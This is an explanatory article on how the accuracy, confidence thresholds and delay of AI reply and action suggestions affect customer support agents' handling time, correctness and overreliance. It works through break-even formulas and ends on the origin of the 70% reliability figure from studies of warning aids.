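# How the accuracy of AI suggestions affects support agents' handling time, correctness and reliance

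## How suggestions enter a support agent's work, and what is measured

Customer support agents handle customers' requests and problems, such as refunds, password resets and missing parcels, by chat, email or telephone. In the past few years, many companies have given their agents software built on large language models that processes the conversation as it happens and suggests what the agent might say or do next. The agent normally decides whether to use each suggestion. Some suggestions are wrong. The model may misread the complaint, cite a policy that does not apply, or propose a refund the customer is not entitled to. How often suggestions must be right before agents work faster and make fewer mistakes depends on the model, the people using it and, to a surprising degree, how "right" and "faster" are defined.

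### A refund chat, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her account shows a service she never ordered, and asks for a refund. *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes this complaint in a manual for an invented retailer. Trained crowdworkers played the retailer's agents in about 10,000 chats. Under the manual, the agent asks for the customer's name or account ID, opens the account, and asks how she heard about the service. The agent then checks the company's system to see whether the charge is a mistake. If it is, the agent removes the service and refunds $40. If it isn't, the agent gives no refund and explains why, for instance that the email telling her about the service was a scam.

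Those agents worked without suggestions, but a model could make them at several points in the chat. After the opening message it can propose a diagnosis, here that the customer disputes an added service. This is harder than it sounds, because the manual separates 55 kinds of request and customers don't know their names. The model can then propose a reply (a request for the account ID), an action (opening the account), another reply, the system query, and finally either the refund or the explanation. After the customer leaves, it can draft the agent's closing note and propose marking the case as solved. A suggestion can therefore be wrong at six or more points in one short chat, and an early error affects later suggestions, since a wrong diagnosis tends to produce a fluent reply to a problem the customer does not have.

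An agent accepts a suggested text by sending it unchanged, edits it by altering the wording before sending, and ignores it by writing something else. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes support chats at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where accepting a suggestion takes one click. These labels are coarse. An edit may move a comma or replace a wrong refund amount, and an agent who finds a suggested diagnosis useful but types the reply in her own words is logged as having ignored the suggestion.

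Some support tools suggest actions as well as replies. Zendesk's *About auto assist*, a help page for one commercial product, lists replies, actions that the software can carry out, and instructions that the agent must carry out by hand. When the shop software Shopify is connected, the actions include looking up an order, cancelling and refunding a whole order, and refunding selected items. According to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, agents can reword a suggested reply but cannot edit a suggested action, so if an action is nearly correct, they must either approve it as it is or do the job themselves. Webex's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions*, however, describes a "moderated" mode in which the agent can change the collected details before approving, and the system records both versions.

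A wrong action is usually harder to undo than a wrong sentence, which an agent can correct in the next message. A refund moves money, and a wrong address may be noticed only after a parcel has been sent there. Actions are also harder to check, because "refund $40" looks equally plausible whether or not the charge was a mistake, and the agent has to look in the company's records to tell.

Some actions run without the agent's approval. Zendesk lets administrators pre-approve actions such as checking an order's status. Webex has an "unmoderated" mode, which it illustrates with an automatic update of a customer's contact details after the customer has confirmed them aloud. An unwanted change of contact details can do much more harm than an unneeded status check. The agent doesn't accept or reject either action beforehand, so neither belongs in a count of how often agents follow suggestions.

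### Where the seconds go

Handling time is the time an agent spends on one contact, including work after the conversation ends. A suggestion can shorten some parts of it and lengthen others.

| Part of handling time | In the refund chat | What a suggestion can save | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The complaint and the account history | A little, if a diagnosis points to the relevant lines | The suggestion itself |
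| Looking things up | The disputed charge and the refund rule | The search, if the agent trusts the answer | A second search to check it |
| Deciding | Refund or explanation | Hesitation over an unfamiliar case | Weighing the suggestion against one's own view |
| Typing | Each message | Nearly all of it, for an accepted reply | Editing |
| After-contact work | The closing note and case status | Drafting the note | Correcting the draft |

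Model delay, the time between the customer's message and the suggestion appearing, adds seconds to handling time if the agent waits for the suggestion before typing.

Many studies measure something narrower or broader than handling time. Ni and colleagues use chat duration, the time from the start of a chat to its end, which leaves out after-contact work but includes waiting for the customer. The average chat lasted 466 seconds. Customers' delays before replying made up 261 of those seconds and agents' delays 171, so even if agents had replied instantly, chats would have lasted more than half as long. Agents also had about 2.7 chats open at once and spent an average of 181 seconds of each chat in another one, so shortening a chat by 20 seconds probably doesn't save 20 seconds of labour.

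A wrong suggestion most obviously slows agents down when they are looking something up. In *Ask Me Anything*, Rome, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave agents at the American telecommunications company Comcast a tool that answers typed questions from company documents. In conversations that involved a search, agents spent about 10% less time with the tool than with the ordinary search, which required opening a separate program. The researchers treat this saving as a fair proxy for the quality of the answers, because a bad answer would send the agent back to the old search and duplicate the work. But this covers only the errors agents notice, since an agent who unknowingly passes on a wrong answer loses no time. When Rome and colleagues later improved how the tool ranked documents, the share of agents' feedback that was positive rose by 8.9% in relative terms, but average handling time did not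 change significantly.

An unnoticed error tends to take up time later, when an agent has to correct it, reverse a refund or handle a second chat. Handling time usually excludes this repair work because companies record time per contact, and a customer who comes back two days later, perhaps to a different agent, starts a new record. Alibaba tracks such returns as a separate outcome, and Ni and colleagues report that customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats. Not every return means that the agent made a mistake, since some issues take several contacts. But at Alibaba's average chat length, one extra repeat chat cancels out a 20-second saving on 23 others. Evaluating agents on handling time alone will therefore favour those who accept every suggestion quickly.

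### Three ways to score a suggestion

Suggestion accuracy is the share of suggestions shown that are correct for the case. The three common ways to decide whether a suggestion is correct are asking an expert, comparing it with what the agent did, and asking agents whether they would use it.

Expert judgement comes closest to the definition, if the expert can see the facts. A good manual makes judging actions fairly mechanical. Chen and colleagues could compare each predicted action with the one their manual required, so a 30% discount counts as wrong if the policy allows 15%, even if the customer asked for 30%. Free text is harder to judge. In *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023), Howell, Christian and colleagues had professional annotators rate suggested replies for a retailer that uses support software from their company, LivePerson. The annotators couldn't see the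 retailer's knowledge base, so they assumed that every factual statement was true. Under that assumption, they rated one model's replies as more helpful than those human agents had actually sent. Such ratings measure relevance and tone, but can't detect a wrong refund rule.

Matching a model's suggestions against what agents did is easy, because the records already exist. But it penalises the model for every legitimate difference in approach, so the score can be much lower than one based on agents' reviews. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports several scores for a single system at Airbnb. Agents who reviewed its replies for factual accuracy and adherence to policy gave it a correctness score of 88%, while its overlap with the sources that agents cited was 0.13. (The overlap is the number of sources both cited, divided by the number either cited. If the model cites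 two documents, the agent cites three, and they share one, the score is 1/4.) Both figures can be right, since one measures replies and the other measures sources, but a manager who saw only the overlap would think the system nearly useless.

Scoring suggestions by whether they match the agent's action has a worse defect once agents can see the suggestions. If an agent accepts a wrong suggestion, the two match and the error is recorded as a success. The model therefore appears more accurate as agents defer to it more. It is safer to compare suggestions with the actions of agents who have not seen them.

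Many operators track how willing agents are to use suggestions. Howell and colleagues showed experienced agents suggestions for 287 conversations and asked whether they would use, edit or ignore each one. As a control, some of the suggestions were replies that a colleague had really sent. Agents said they would use these 77% of the time, edit them 12% of the time and ignore them 10% of the time. Agreement between agents was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So even if a model wrote exactly like a competent colleague, agents would edit or ignore more than a fifth of its replies, largely because of personal taste. Acceptance rates therefore shouldn't be read as accuracy rates.

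Agents' reports can also differ from their actions. Reviewers at Airbnb compared agents' stated decisions to adopt or reject a reply with the messages they then sent, and found the two consistent in about 78% of cases. Some agents rejected a reply because of its formatting and then used the same formatting themselves. Training on agents' preferences may also improve one measure while worsening another. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the replies that agents clearly preferred, the helpfulness score rose from 0.69 to 0.77, but the overlap with agents' sources fell from 0.12 to 0.11. Training only on the preferred replies that agents had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.72, but increased the overlap to 0.14.

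Whichever method an operator picks, measured accuracy depends on the unit of scoring. Chen and colleagues give the example of a four-turn chat in which a model always gets the third turn wrong. Its accuracy is 75% when scored by turn and 0% when scored by whole chat. They propose a compromise that calculates, for each possible starting turn, the share of remaining steps the model gets right before its first error. Averaging these shares gives 45.8%. Their chats contain almost four actions on average. If each suggested action were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, only about two-thirds of chats with four actions would contain no wrong suggestion.

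### Following, rejecting and failing to notice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the agent acts on wrong advice. For example, the model proposes the $40 refund, and the agent approves it without running the system query that would have shown there was no charge to refund. In an error of omission, the agent misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the customer mentions in passing that she typed her password into the page linked from the email, but no warning appears, and the agent closes the case without securing the account.

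Overreliance means following wrong suggestions, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. An overall acceptance rate doesn't show how much of either occurs. For example, two agents might each see 100 suggestions, 80 of them correct, and each accept 80. The first accepts suggestions without checking them, and takes 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. The second checks, and takes 76 correct and 4 wrong. The difference shows only when acceptance is measured separately for correct and wrong suggestions. The first agent accepts 80% of both kinds, while the second accepts 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. These rates don't include omissions, because there was no suggestion to accept.

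Estimates of the value of suggestions often leave this out. Howell and colleagues assume that agents read every suggestion carefully, and they exclude the cost of sending a wrong reply, which they call a critical area for further study. They also note that their raters earned a flat fee per judgement, whereas agents with handling-time targets may feel pressure to accept more suggestions.

### What "the accuracy threshold" can mean

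People who ask how accurate suggestions need to be may mean any of three quantities. One is break-even accuracy for time, the suggestion accuracy at which handling time is the same with and without suggestions. It depends on how long a suggestion takes to read, how much typing time a good one saves, and how long a bad one takes to discard.

Break-even accuracy for correctness is the model accuracy at which agents get the same share of cases right with or without suggestions, regardless of how long they take. It depends on the agents' unaided accuracy (the share of cases they get right without suggestions) and on how well they tell good suggestions from bad. Agents who accept every suggestion are exactly as accurate as the model, so they gain only if the model's accuracy is higher than their unaided accuracy. Agents who catch most errors can gain from a considerably less accurate model. The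 break-even accuracy for time may be different. Where it is lower, a model whose accuracy falls between the two makes agents faster but more often wrong.

The display threshold is a software setting for the minimum model confidence at which the agent sees a suggestion. In Zendesk's confidence mode, a suggestion appears only if its score is high enough, although the agent can still request one manually. The score combines several factors, including whether the suggestion draws on retrieved documents, addresses the customer's issue precisely and avoids unsupported information. A score of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily mean that 80% of suggestions with that score are correct. To find out, an operator has to compare the scores with cases in which suggestions have been judged correct or incorrect.

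Raising the display threshold should make the remaining suggestions more accurate, if the confidence score is at all related to correctness, but it also leaves agents without suggestions on more of their contacts. Zendesk lets administrators tag certain cases to receive suggestions regardless of the confidence score, so the suggestions agents see may be much less accurate than the threshold implies.

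## Calculating the accuracy at which suggestions start to help

In 2023, LivePerson's researchers published assumptions about how many seconds a suggested reply saves or wastes, while working out whether a language model covers its running costs. Their figures imply that suggestions start to save time at a low accuracy, but that this threshold rises steeply if agents send some of the wrong suggestions to customers.

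### LivePerson's cost model

Howell and colleagues value an average suggested message with a formula they call Expected Net Cost Savings:

Net saving = P(use) × S(use) + P(edit) × S(edit) + P(ignore) × S(ignore) − C

Each P is the share of suggestions that agents use, edit or ignore. Each S is the labour cost saved in that case, and C is the cost of generating the suggestion. The timings are assumptions. An agent earns $10 an hour and takes 30 seconds to write a message unaided. Using a suggestion unchanged saves 25 seconds, and editing one saves 20. Ignoring one adds 5 seconds, because the agent reads it before writing the message.

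The shares come from the ratings by the retailer's agents, and multiplying them by the assumed timings gives the seconds saved.

| Who or what wrote the suggestion | Use | Edit | Ignore | Seconds saved per message | Net saving per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distilled (a small, cheap model) | 57% | 16% | 28% | 16.1 | 4.47 cents |
| Cohere | 58% | 20% | 22% | 17.4 | 4.58 cents |
| GPT-3 | 69% | 14% | 17% | 19.2 | 4.24 cents |
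| A colleague | 77% | 12% | 10% | 21.2 | – |

GPT-3 saved the most time but the least money, because each of its suggestions cost 1.09 cents to generate, compared with about a thousandth of a cent for the distilled GPT-2. That ranking depends on 2023 prices. If generation were free, GPT-3 would save almost 0.9 cents more per message than the distilled GPT-2. Suggesting replies that a colleague had actually sent would have saved only two seconds more than GPT-3's suggestions, so on these assumptions there was little to gain from better wording.

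To add accuracy to the formula, suppose that agents use every correct suggestion, ignore every wrong one and never edit. If p is suggestion accuracy, a message takes 5 seconds with probability p and 35 seconds otherwise, or 35 − 30p seconds on average. This equals the unaided 30 seconds when p is 5/30, or about 17%. Agents would lose no time even if five suggestions in six were wrong, because discarding a wrong suggestion takes 5 seconds, a fifth of the 25 seconds that a correct one saves.

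Even that low figure depends on a guess about reading time. In an appendix, Howell and colleagues use a different set of timings, in which rejecting a suggestion and composing a reply takes 30 seconds, the same as composing one unaided. Bad suggestions then add no time, so any accuracy above zero saves time.

The choice of test conversations probably also makes the models look better than they are. The researchers picked common situations in which a model could often write the reply without looking anything up in the company's database. The test therefore likely underrepresents chats that depend on an order's status or an account's history, where a fluent suggestion can easily be wrong.

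### When agents accept some of the errors

The 17% figure holds only if agents catch every error. Suppose instead that they accept 90% of correct suggestions and 50% of wrong ones, and that each accepted error later takes 180 seconds to repair. The 180 seconds is illustrative but plausible, since dividing Alibaba's average chat length by the number of chats an agent has open gives roughly 173 seconds of the agent's time for one repeat chat. The average would also be 180 seconds if one accepted error in ten led to half an hour of work and the rest to none.

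A message now takes an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35 = 8 seconds of work when the suggestion is correct, and 0.5 × (5 + 180) + 0.5 × 35 = 110 seconds when it is wrong. The expected time per message is therefore 110 − 102p seconds, and the break-even accuracy rises to 80/102, or about 78%.

Most companies would not see this in their handling-time figures, which leave out repair time. Without it, a wrong suggestion averages only 20 seconds, because half the time the agent sends it and moves on. Expected time becomes 20 − 12p seconds, which is below 30 at any accuracy, so even a model that was always wrong would cut recorded handling time by a third. At 60% accuracy, the company would record about 13 seconds per message while its agents actually spent about 49.

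The same calculation works for any timings. If a correct suggestion saves G seconds on average and a wrong one adds L seconds, the break-even accuracy is L/(G + L). The table shows how this accuracy changes with repair time and with the share of wrong suggestions agents accept. LivePerson's timings and a 90% acceptance rate for correct suggestions are held fixed.

| Wrong suggestions accepted | No repair time | 60 s per accepted error | 180 s | 600 s |
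|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 27% | 48% | 74% |
| 50% | Faster at any accuracy | 48% | 78% | 93% |
| 90% | Faster at any accuracy | 59% | 86% | 96% |

An operator could lower the 78% threshold to 48% by cutting repair time from 180 seconds to 60, or by getting agents to catch 90% of errors instead of 50%. Either change may be easier than buying a better model.

Howell and colleagues left out wrong answers, which could cancel out GPT-3's time saving. With repairs averaging 180 seconds, the saving of 19.2 seconds would disappear if agents sent a wrong suggestion in about 11% of messages. GPT-3's lead over the small model would disappear if it led agents to accept errors in an additional 1.8% of messages. That could happen if GPT-3's errors were harder to spot because they were more fluent.

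### Break-even accuracy for correctness

Let b be agents' unaided accuracy, c their accuracy after seeing a correct suggestion, and w their accuracy after seeing a wrong one. With suggestion accuracy p, agents get pc + (1 − p)w of cases right. Setting this equal to b gives the break-even accuracy:

p* = (b − w) / (c − w)

The numerator is the harm a wrong suggestion does, and the denominator is the difference in correctness between seeing a correct suggestion and seeing a wrong one. For agents who copy every suggestion, c = 1 and w = 0, so p* = b. If agents do at least as well after a wrong suggestion as they do unaided, perhaps because it prompts them to look again, there is no threshold, and any correct suggestions are an added benefit.

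If the agents who accept 90% of correct suggestions and half of wrong ones are right 80% of the time unaided, including when they reject a suggestion, then c is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, w is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and p* is 0.40/0.58, or about 69%. This is close to the 70% crossover that people often cite from experiments with warning and diagnostic aids, but only because of the numbers chosen here. With the same acceptance rates, agents who are right 60% of the time unaided break even at 45%, and agents who are right 90% of the time break even at 83%. A model that is right 70% of the time would make the weaker agents more accurate and the stronger ones less accurate.

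The accuracy at which suggestions start to save time also depends on how accurate agents are unaided. The 78% figure includes the time to repair wrong suggestions that agents accept, but not mistakes they make on their own, so it applies only to agents who never make mistakes unaided. If agents err in 20% of messages unaided and every mistake takes 180 seconds to repair, an unaided message takes 30 + 0.2 × 180 = 66 seconds, including repairs. With suggestions of accuracy p, recorded time plus the repair of all remaining mistakes comes to about 128 − 116p seconds. The two times are equal when suggestions are 53% accurate, well below 78%.

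For these agents, a model with 60% accuracy saves time even counting the time for all repairs, but it lowers the share of correct messages from 80% to about 75%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a mistake harms the customer, which this calculation leaves out because it measures only agents' time.

### Deciding which suggestions to show

An operator can show some of a model's suggestions and withhold others. If a suggestion has probability q of being right, agents who see it will get the case right with probability qc + (1 − q)w, compared with b without it. Showing it improves correctness only if q is greater than p*.

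Suppose half of a model's suggestions have a 95% chance of being right and half have a 65% chance. Their average accuracy is 80%, above the 69% threshold, and showing all of them raises agents' correctness from 80% to 86.4%. But showing the suggestions with a 65% chance lowers agents' correctness on those cases from 80% to 77.7%. Withholding those suggestions raises overall correctness to 87.6%.

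This rule needs calibrated confidence scores, meaning that 80% of suggestions with a score of 0.8 are right. Ranking suggestions correctly isn't enough, because those with a score of 0.8 could still be right only 60% of the time. They would then pass a 0.69 threshold and make agents less accurate than they would be unaided.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) illustrates the damage with a model that combines effort and error. Accepting a recommendation takes no effort. It scores one point if the recommendation is right and loses a penalty if it is wrong. In one example, a person who solves the task alone is always right, but the effort subtracts half a point, and the penalty for an error is one point. Solving therefore scores 0.5, while accepting a recommendation with a chance q of being right scores 2q − 1 on average, so a rational person accepts once q passes 75%. When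 a recommendation comes with high confidence but is usually wrong, the person accepts it and the expected score is negative, whereas solving the task alone would have scored 0.5.

A similar rule exists for time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived it for Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. They show that a suggestion wastes time if the chance of the programmer accepting it is below

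(checking time + delay) / (writing time − editing time)

With LivePerson's 5 seconds of checking, 30 seconds of writing, and no editing or delay, the threshold is again 5/30, or about 17%. If every accepted suggestion needs 5 seconds of editing, the threshold rises to 20%.

The formula uses the chance of acceptance, which equals the chance of being correct only if people accept all correct suggestions and no wrong ones. Mozannar and colleagues chose acceptance partly because it was easier to predict than the time a suggestion would save. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. But they found that selecting suggestions by how likely people were to accept them could lower quality, for example by favouring fragments over complete pieces of code. In customer support, this method could favour bland replies that agents readily send but that don't resolve the problem.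 It would also favour wrong answers that look right.

The threshold should vary from case to case because agents' unaided accuracy does. With the acceptance rates used above, agents who get 95% of password resets right need suggestions with at least a 91% chance of being correct. For unusual billing disputes, which they get right half the time, a 36% chance is enough. With a single cut-off of 69%, agents would see harmful suggestions on password resets and miss useful ones on billing disputes.

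Showing agents the score may also affect which suggestions they accept. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) cites research in which people's acceptance of advice depended on the AI's reported confidence and on their confidence in their own decision, which may be miscalibrated. An operator who starts showing scores should therefore measure c and w again.

### What a few seconds of delay cost

Model delay raises break-even accuracy because agents who wait for suggestions also wait for the bad ones. The size of the increase depends on how much time each percentage point of accuracy saves. If agents catch every error, expected time is 35 − 30p seconds, so each point saves 0.3 seconds. A model that takes 3 seconds longer must then be 10 points more accurate to make up for the delay. If agents accept half the errors and each accepted error takes 180 seconds to repair, a point saves about 1 second,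 and the slower model needs to be only about 3 points more accurate.

An operator who looks only at recorded handling time would require a far larger gain in accuracy to justify a 3-second delay. Without repair time, the formula is 20 − 12p, so each percentage point of accuracy saves 0.12 seconds, and offsetting the delay takes a gain of 25 points.

Delay could also have changed which model saved more time in LivePerson's comparison. GPT-3's suggestions saved 3.1 seconds more per message than the distilled GPT-2's, so about 3 seconds of extra waiting would have cancelled that advantage. Howell and colleagues required their own models to respond within half a second at peak hours. The distilled GPT-2 took 12 milliseconds on the faster of the two chips they tested. The largest GPT-2 took 128 milliseconds on that chip and 620 on the slower one, which exceeded the limit.

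Newer models can take much longer, especially if they reason before answering. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unprompted, found that most models responded within 5 seconds when they answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, two models took 13 to 14 seconds and a third took about 22, and performance did not improve consistently. To make up for ten extra seconds, accuracy would have to rise by 33 points if agents caught every error, or by about 10 points if they accepted half of the errors.

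In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when they built an assistant for a bargaining game with 60-second turns. Their model took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond. A stronger one did slightly better in simulations but took over 40 seconds, so they rejected it as impractical. They believe that even the shorter delay made the 243 players more likely to act without help. But they didn't vary the delay, and some players had other reasons to refuse help, such as distrust of AI.

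Mozannar and colleagues point out that a delay loses time only if the user is waiting for the suggestion. A support agent has to read the customer's message anyway and may be busy in another chat. If she starts typing instead of waiting, she loses no time to the delay, but a suggestion that arrives 10 seconds into a reply that takes 30 seconds to type can replace only the remaining 20 seconds of work.

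Two randomised experiments have tested how people react to slower answers, though neither involved support agents. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. The delay had no detectable effect on how often people wrote prompts, copied text or asked for a new answer. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did (5.8 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale), and as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. Some participants took the wait as a sign that the AI was thinking. Participants in this study had asked for help and had no customer waiting, so they probably tolerated delay better than agents would.

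*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes a test in which Intercom, a customer support software company, added a delay of 5 to 20 seconds to a random 10% of its chatbot's conversations. The measured resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from customers who didn't respond to the answer or ask for a human, which Intercom counts as an assumed resolution. Some of them had presumably given up. Confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says the answer helped, also seemed to rise by 0.4 percentage points at the longer delays. Satisfaction ratings showed no clear change.

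An operator comparing two models could therefore mistake an effect of speed for an effect of accuracy. When a new version is faster, Tabacof recommends adding a third group that gets the new version slowed to the old version's speed.

A pause may be worth the added time if it comes after the suggestion. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), when people's trust in the AI was low, researchers made them wait 10 seconds before seeing its recommendation, with a message that the AI was thinking. This did not make their decisions more accurate. When trust was high, the researchers showed the recommendation at once but made people wait 10 seconds before deciding, which reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Suppose such a pause cut the share of wrong suggestions that support agents accept from 50% to 20%. If each repair takes 180 seconds and the model is right 70% of the time, expected time per message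 would fall from about 39 seconds to 35, including the pause. If the model is right 80% of the time, expected time would rise by a second.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed AI systems, found that delay remained a serious bottleneck for live conversation, which is where support agents use suggestions. Among all respondents, 59.3% called delay a marginal issue and 14.8% a critical one, but 15 of the 20 systems that the researchers studied in detail work in the background, with nobody waiting.

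### Agents change how carefully they check

All of the thresholds above assume fixed acceptance rates, with agents checking just as carefully whether accuracy rises or falls. In practice, acceptance depends on more than the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers watch recordings of their work and label what they were doing when each suggestion appeared. With these labels, predictions of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion were 84% accurate, up from 62% without them. Support agents presumably check less when several customers are waiting.

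Rational agents may also change their checking abruptly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, use the AI's output after checking it, or use it unchecked. If the worker detects a share d of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the chance of success is p + (1 − p)db. This is the earlier formula for correctness with c = 1 and w = db. In the paper's main example, the AI is right 65% of the time (p) and the worker 75% (b), so the worker has to detect about 38% of the AI's errors to match her unaided accuracy.

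Whether she checks that carefully depends on what she gains from it. In the model, a worker weighs the benefit of success against her own effort, and her best choice is always to use the AI on every task of a given kind or on none. A tiny change in her ability to detect errors, or in the AI's accuracy, can therefore switch her from working alone to accepting output with little or no checking. The switch can benefit her but harm the employer, who bears losses that she does not. A support agent with a handling-time target is in this position, because checking adds to her handling time, while a colleague may have to fix the errors she misses by not checking.

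A more accurate model can make final decisions worse. In *Working with AI*, Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024) study a person who cares about being right but also about whether the AI was right, perhaps because a mistake shared with the AI may be easier to excuse than one made by overriding it. Once the AI is accurate enough, her safest choice is to copy it and stop using what she knows.

Suppose 60% of refund claims are invalid and an agent's own judgement is right 80% of the time. She earns 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for a mistake the model also makes, and loses 3 for overriding a correct suggestion. If the model's accuracy is just under 75%, her best policy under Lagziel and Tsodikovich's conditions is to approve a refund only when she and the model both think the claim is valid, and 81% of her decisions are correct. Just above 75%, her best policy is to copy the model, and correctness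 drops to 75%. It doesn't return to 81% until the model's accuracy reaches 81%. The drop comes entirely from the extra penalty for overriding a correct suggestion, which a manager could remove.

### When agents with suggestions beat the model alone

An operator who could let the model answer customers directly also needs to know whether agents with suggestions are more accurate than the model alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and beat both in only 30% of cases.

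In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The proof assumes that when the two agree, the final answer is always the one they agree on. The combination is then more accurate if and only if, in disagreements, the person is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer, and the AI is right more often than wrong when she switches to its answer.

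They apply this to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Their counts can also be used to calculate p* for real people. In the table, b, c and w mean the same as before.

| Study | Unaided (b) | After correct advice (c) | After wrong advice (w) | Break-even (p*) | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
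| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 83% | 29% | 57% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 89% | 86% | None | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 84% | 49% | 69% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 90% | 39% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 90% | 63% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 95% | 42% | 66% | 73% | 80% |

The AI's accuracy was above break-even in all six studies that had a threshold, and clinicians became more accurate in all seven. But they were more accurate than the AI itself in only the three studies of X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who often rejected its answers when they were right. When readers of knee MRIs kept their own answer after the AI disagreed, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Campagner and colleagues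 call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from making the corrections that would improve the combined result further.

Support agents may well be more easily swayed by the AI than these clinicians, who had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Agents usually see the suggestion before they have decided on an answer.

These counts also show a weakness in the formula for p*, which uses a single unaided accuracy, as if people did equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. In the ECG study, clinicians working alone were right on 71% of the cases where the AI was right but only 33% of those where it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those cases from 33% to 29%, whereas the formula counts a drop from 59% to 29%. Using the separate figures lowers break-even accuracy from 57% to about 27%. The AI in the study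 helped by either calculation, but the two give very different estimates of how much less accurate it could have been before it did harm. Operators should therefore be wary of using p* to judge a model much better or worse than the one agents were tested with.

When the agent and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, wrong suggestions do less harm, because the agent would often have been wrong anyway, but she is also less able to correct the model. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* proves that above a certain correlation between the two sets of errors, no way of combining their answers can be more accurate than the better of the two alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Prompts designed to make the models err on different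 cases from people had limited success.

A more promising approach is to give the model information that agents lack. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus a penalty for using the advice badly. The paper studies people who treat the AI's view as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, an agent and the model both read a customer's message saying she was charged twice, and the model suggests a refund. The agent takes the suggestion as confirmation of the double charge, although neither has checked the payment record.

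In Amin and colleagues' analysis, the effect of improving a model depends on how much of the model's information the person already has. If the share is low, even a weak model helps. If it is intermediate, a weak model makes people perform worse than they would alone, and only a stronger one helps. If it is high, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the model alone, never the person advised by the model. They argue that this share stays roughly constant as models get better at using the same sources. An experienced agent will therefore still have much of the information available to a support model that has access only to the chat and the manual, however capable the model becomes, unless the company also connects it to records that agents don't normally check.

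## Experiments with warning and diagnostic aids: where the 70% figure comes from

The 70% figure comes from psychologists' research on how people respond to imperfect advice, which predates AI-written replies and mostly used alarms in simulated cockpits. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 comparisons from 20 studies in which people did a task with an imperfect aid and without one. When the aid was right less than about 70% of the time, people tended to do worse than with no aid at all. The title of their 2005 draft, *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?*, posed the threshold as a question, and later work gives good reasons to still consider it unsettled.

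### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 70%

The aids were diagnostic, meaning they took in evidence and reported on the state of the world, usually by sounding an alert or staying silent. People used them while flying simulators, driving or searching displays for targets, often with a second task at the same time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out the rules for including a study. Participants had to be able to see all the evidence the aid used and know that it made mistakes, and the study needed a condition with no aid.

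Reliability meant the share of all occasions on which the aid was right:

Reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + correct rejections + misses + false alarms)

When there is a real problem, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. When there is no problem, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. In a few studies with several levels of reliability, the scores went up to +2 or down to −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Schuler (2024) reports in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores.

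"Performance" could mean errors or response time, usually on the task that the aid supported but sometimes on the other task people were doing. An aid below the crossover might therefore have made people slower, less accurate or worse at the other task, and the line doesn't distinguish between these.

### A drone flight with unreliable alerts

An experiment from the same laboratory shows how an aid can do harm. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they looked for small camouflaged objects on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. They had 30 seconds to notice each of the ten failures.

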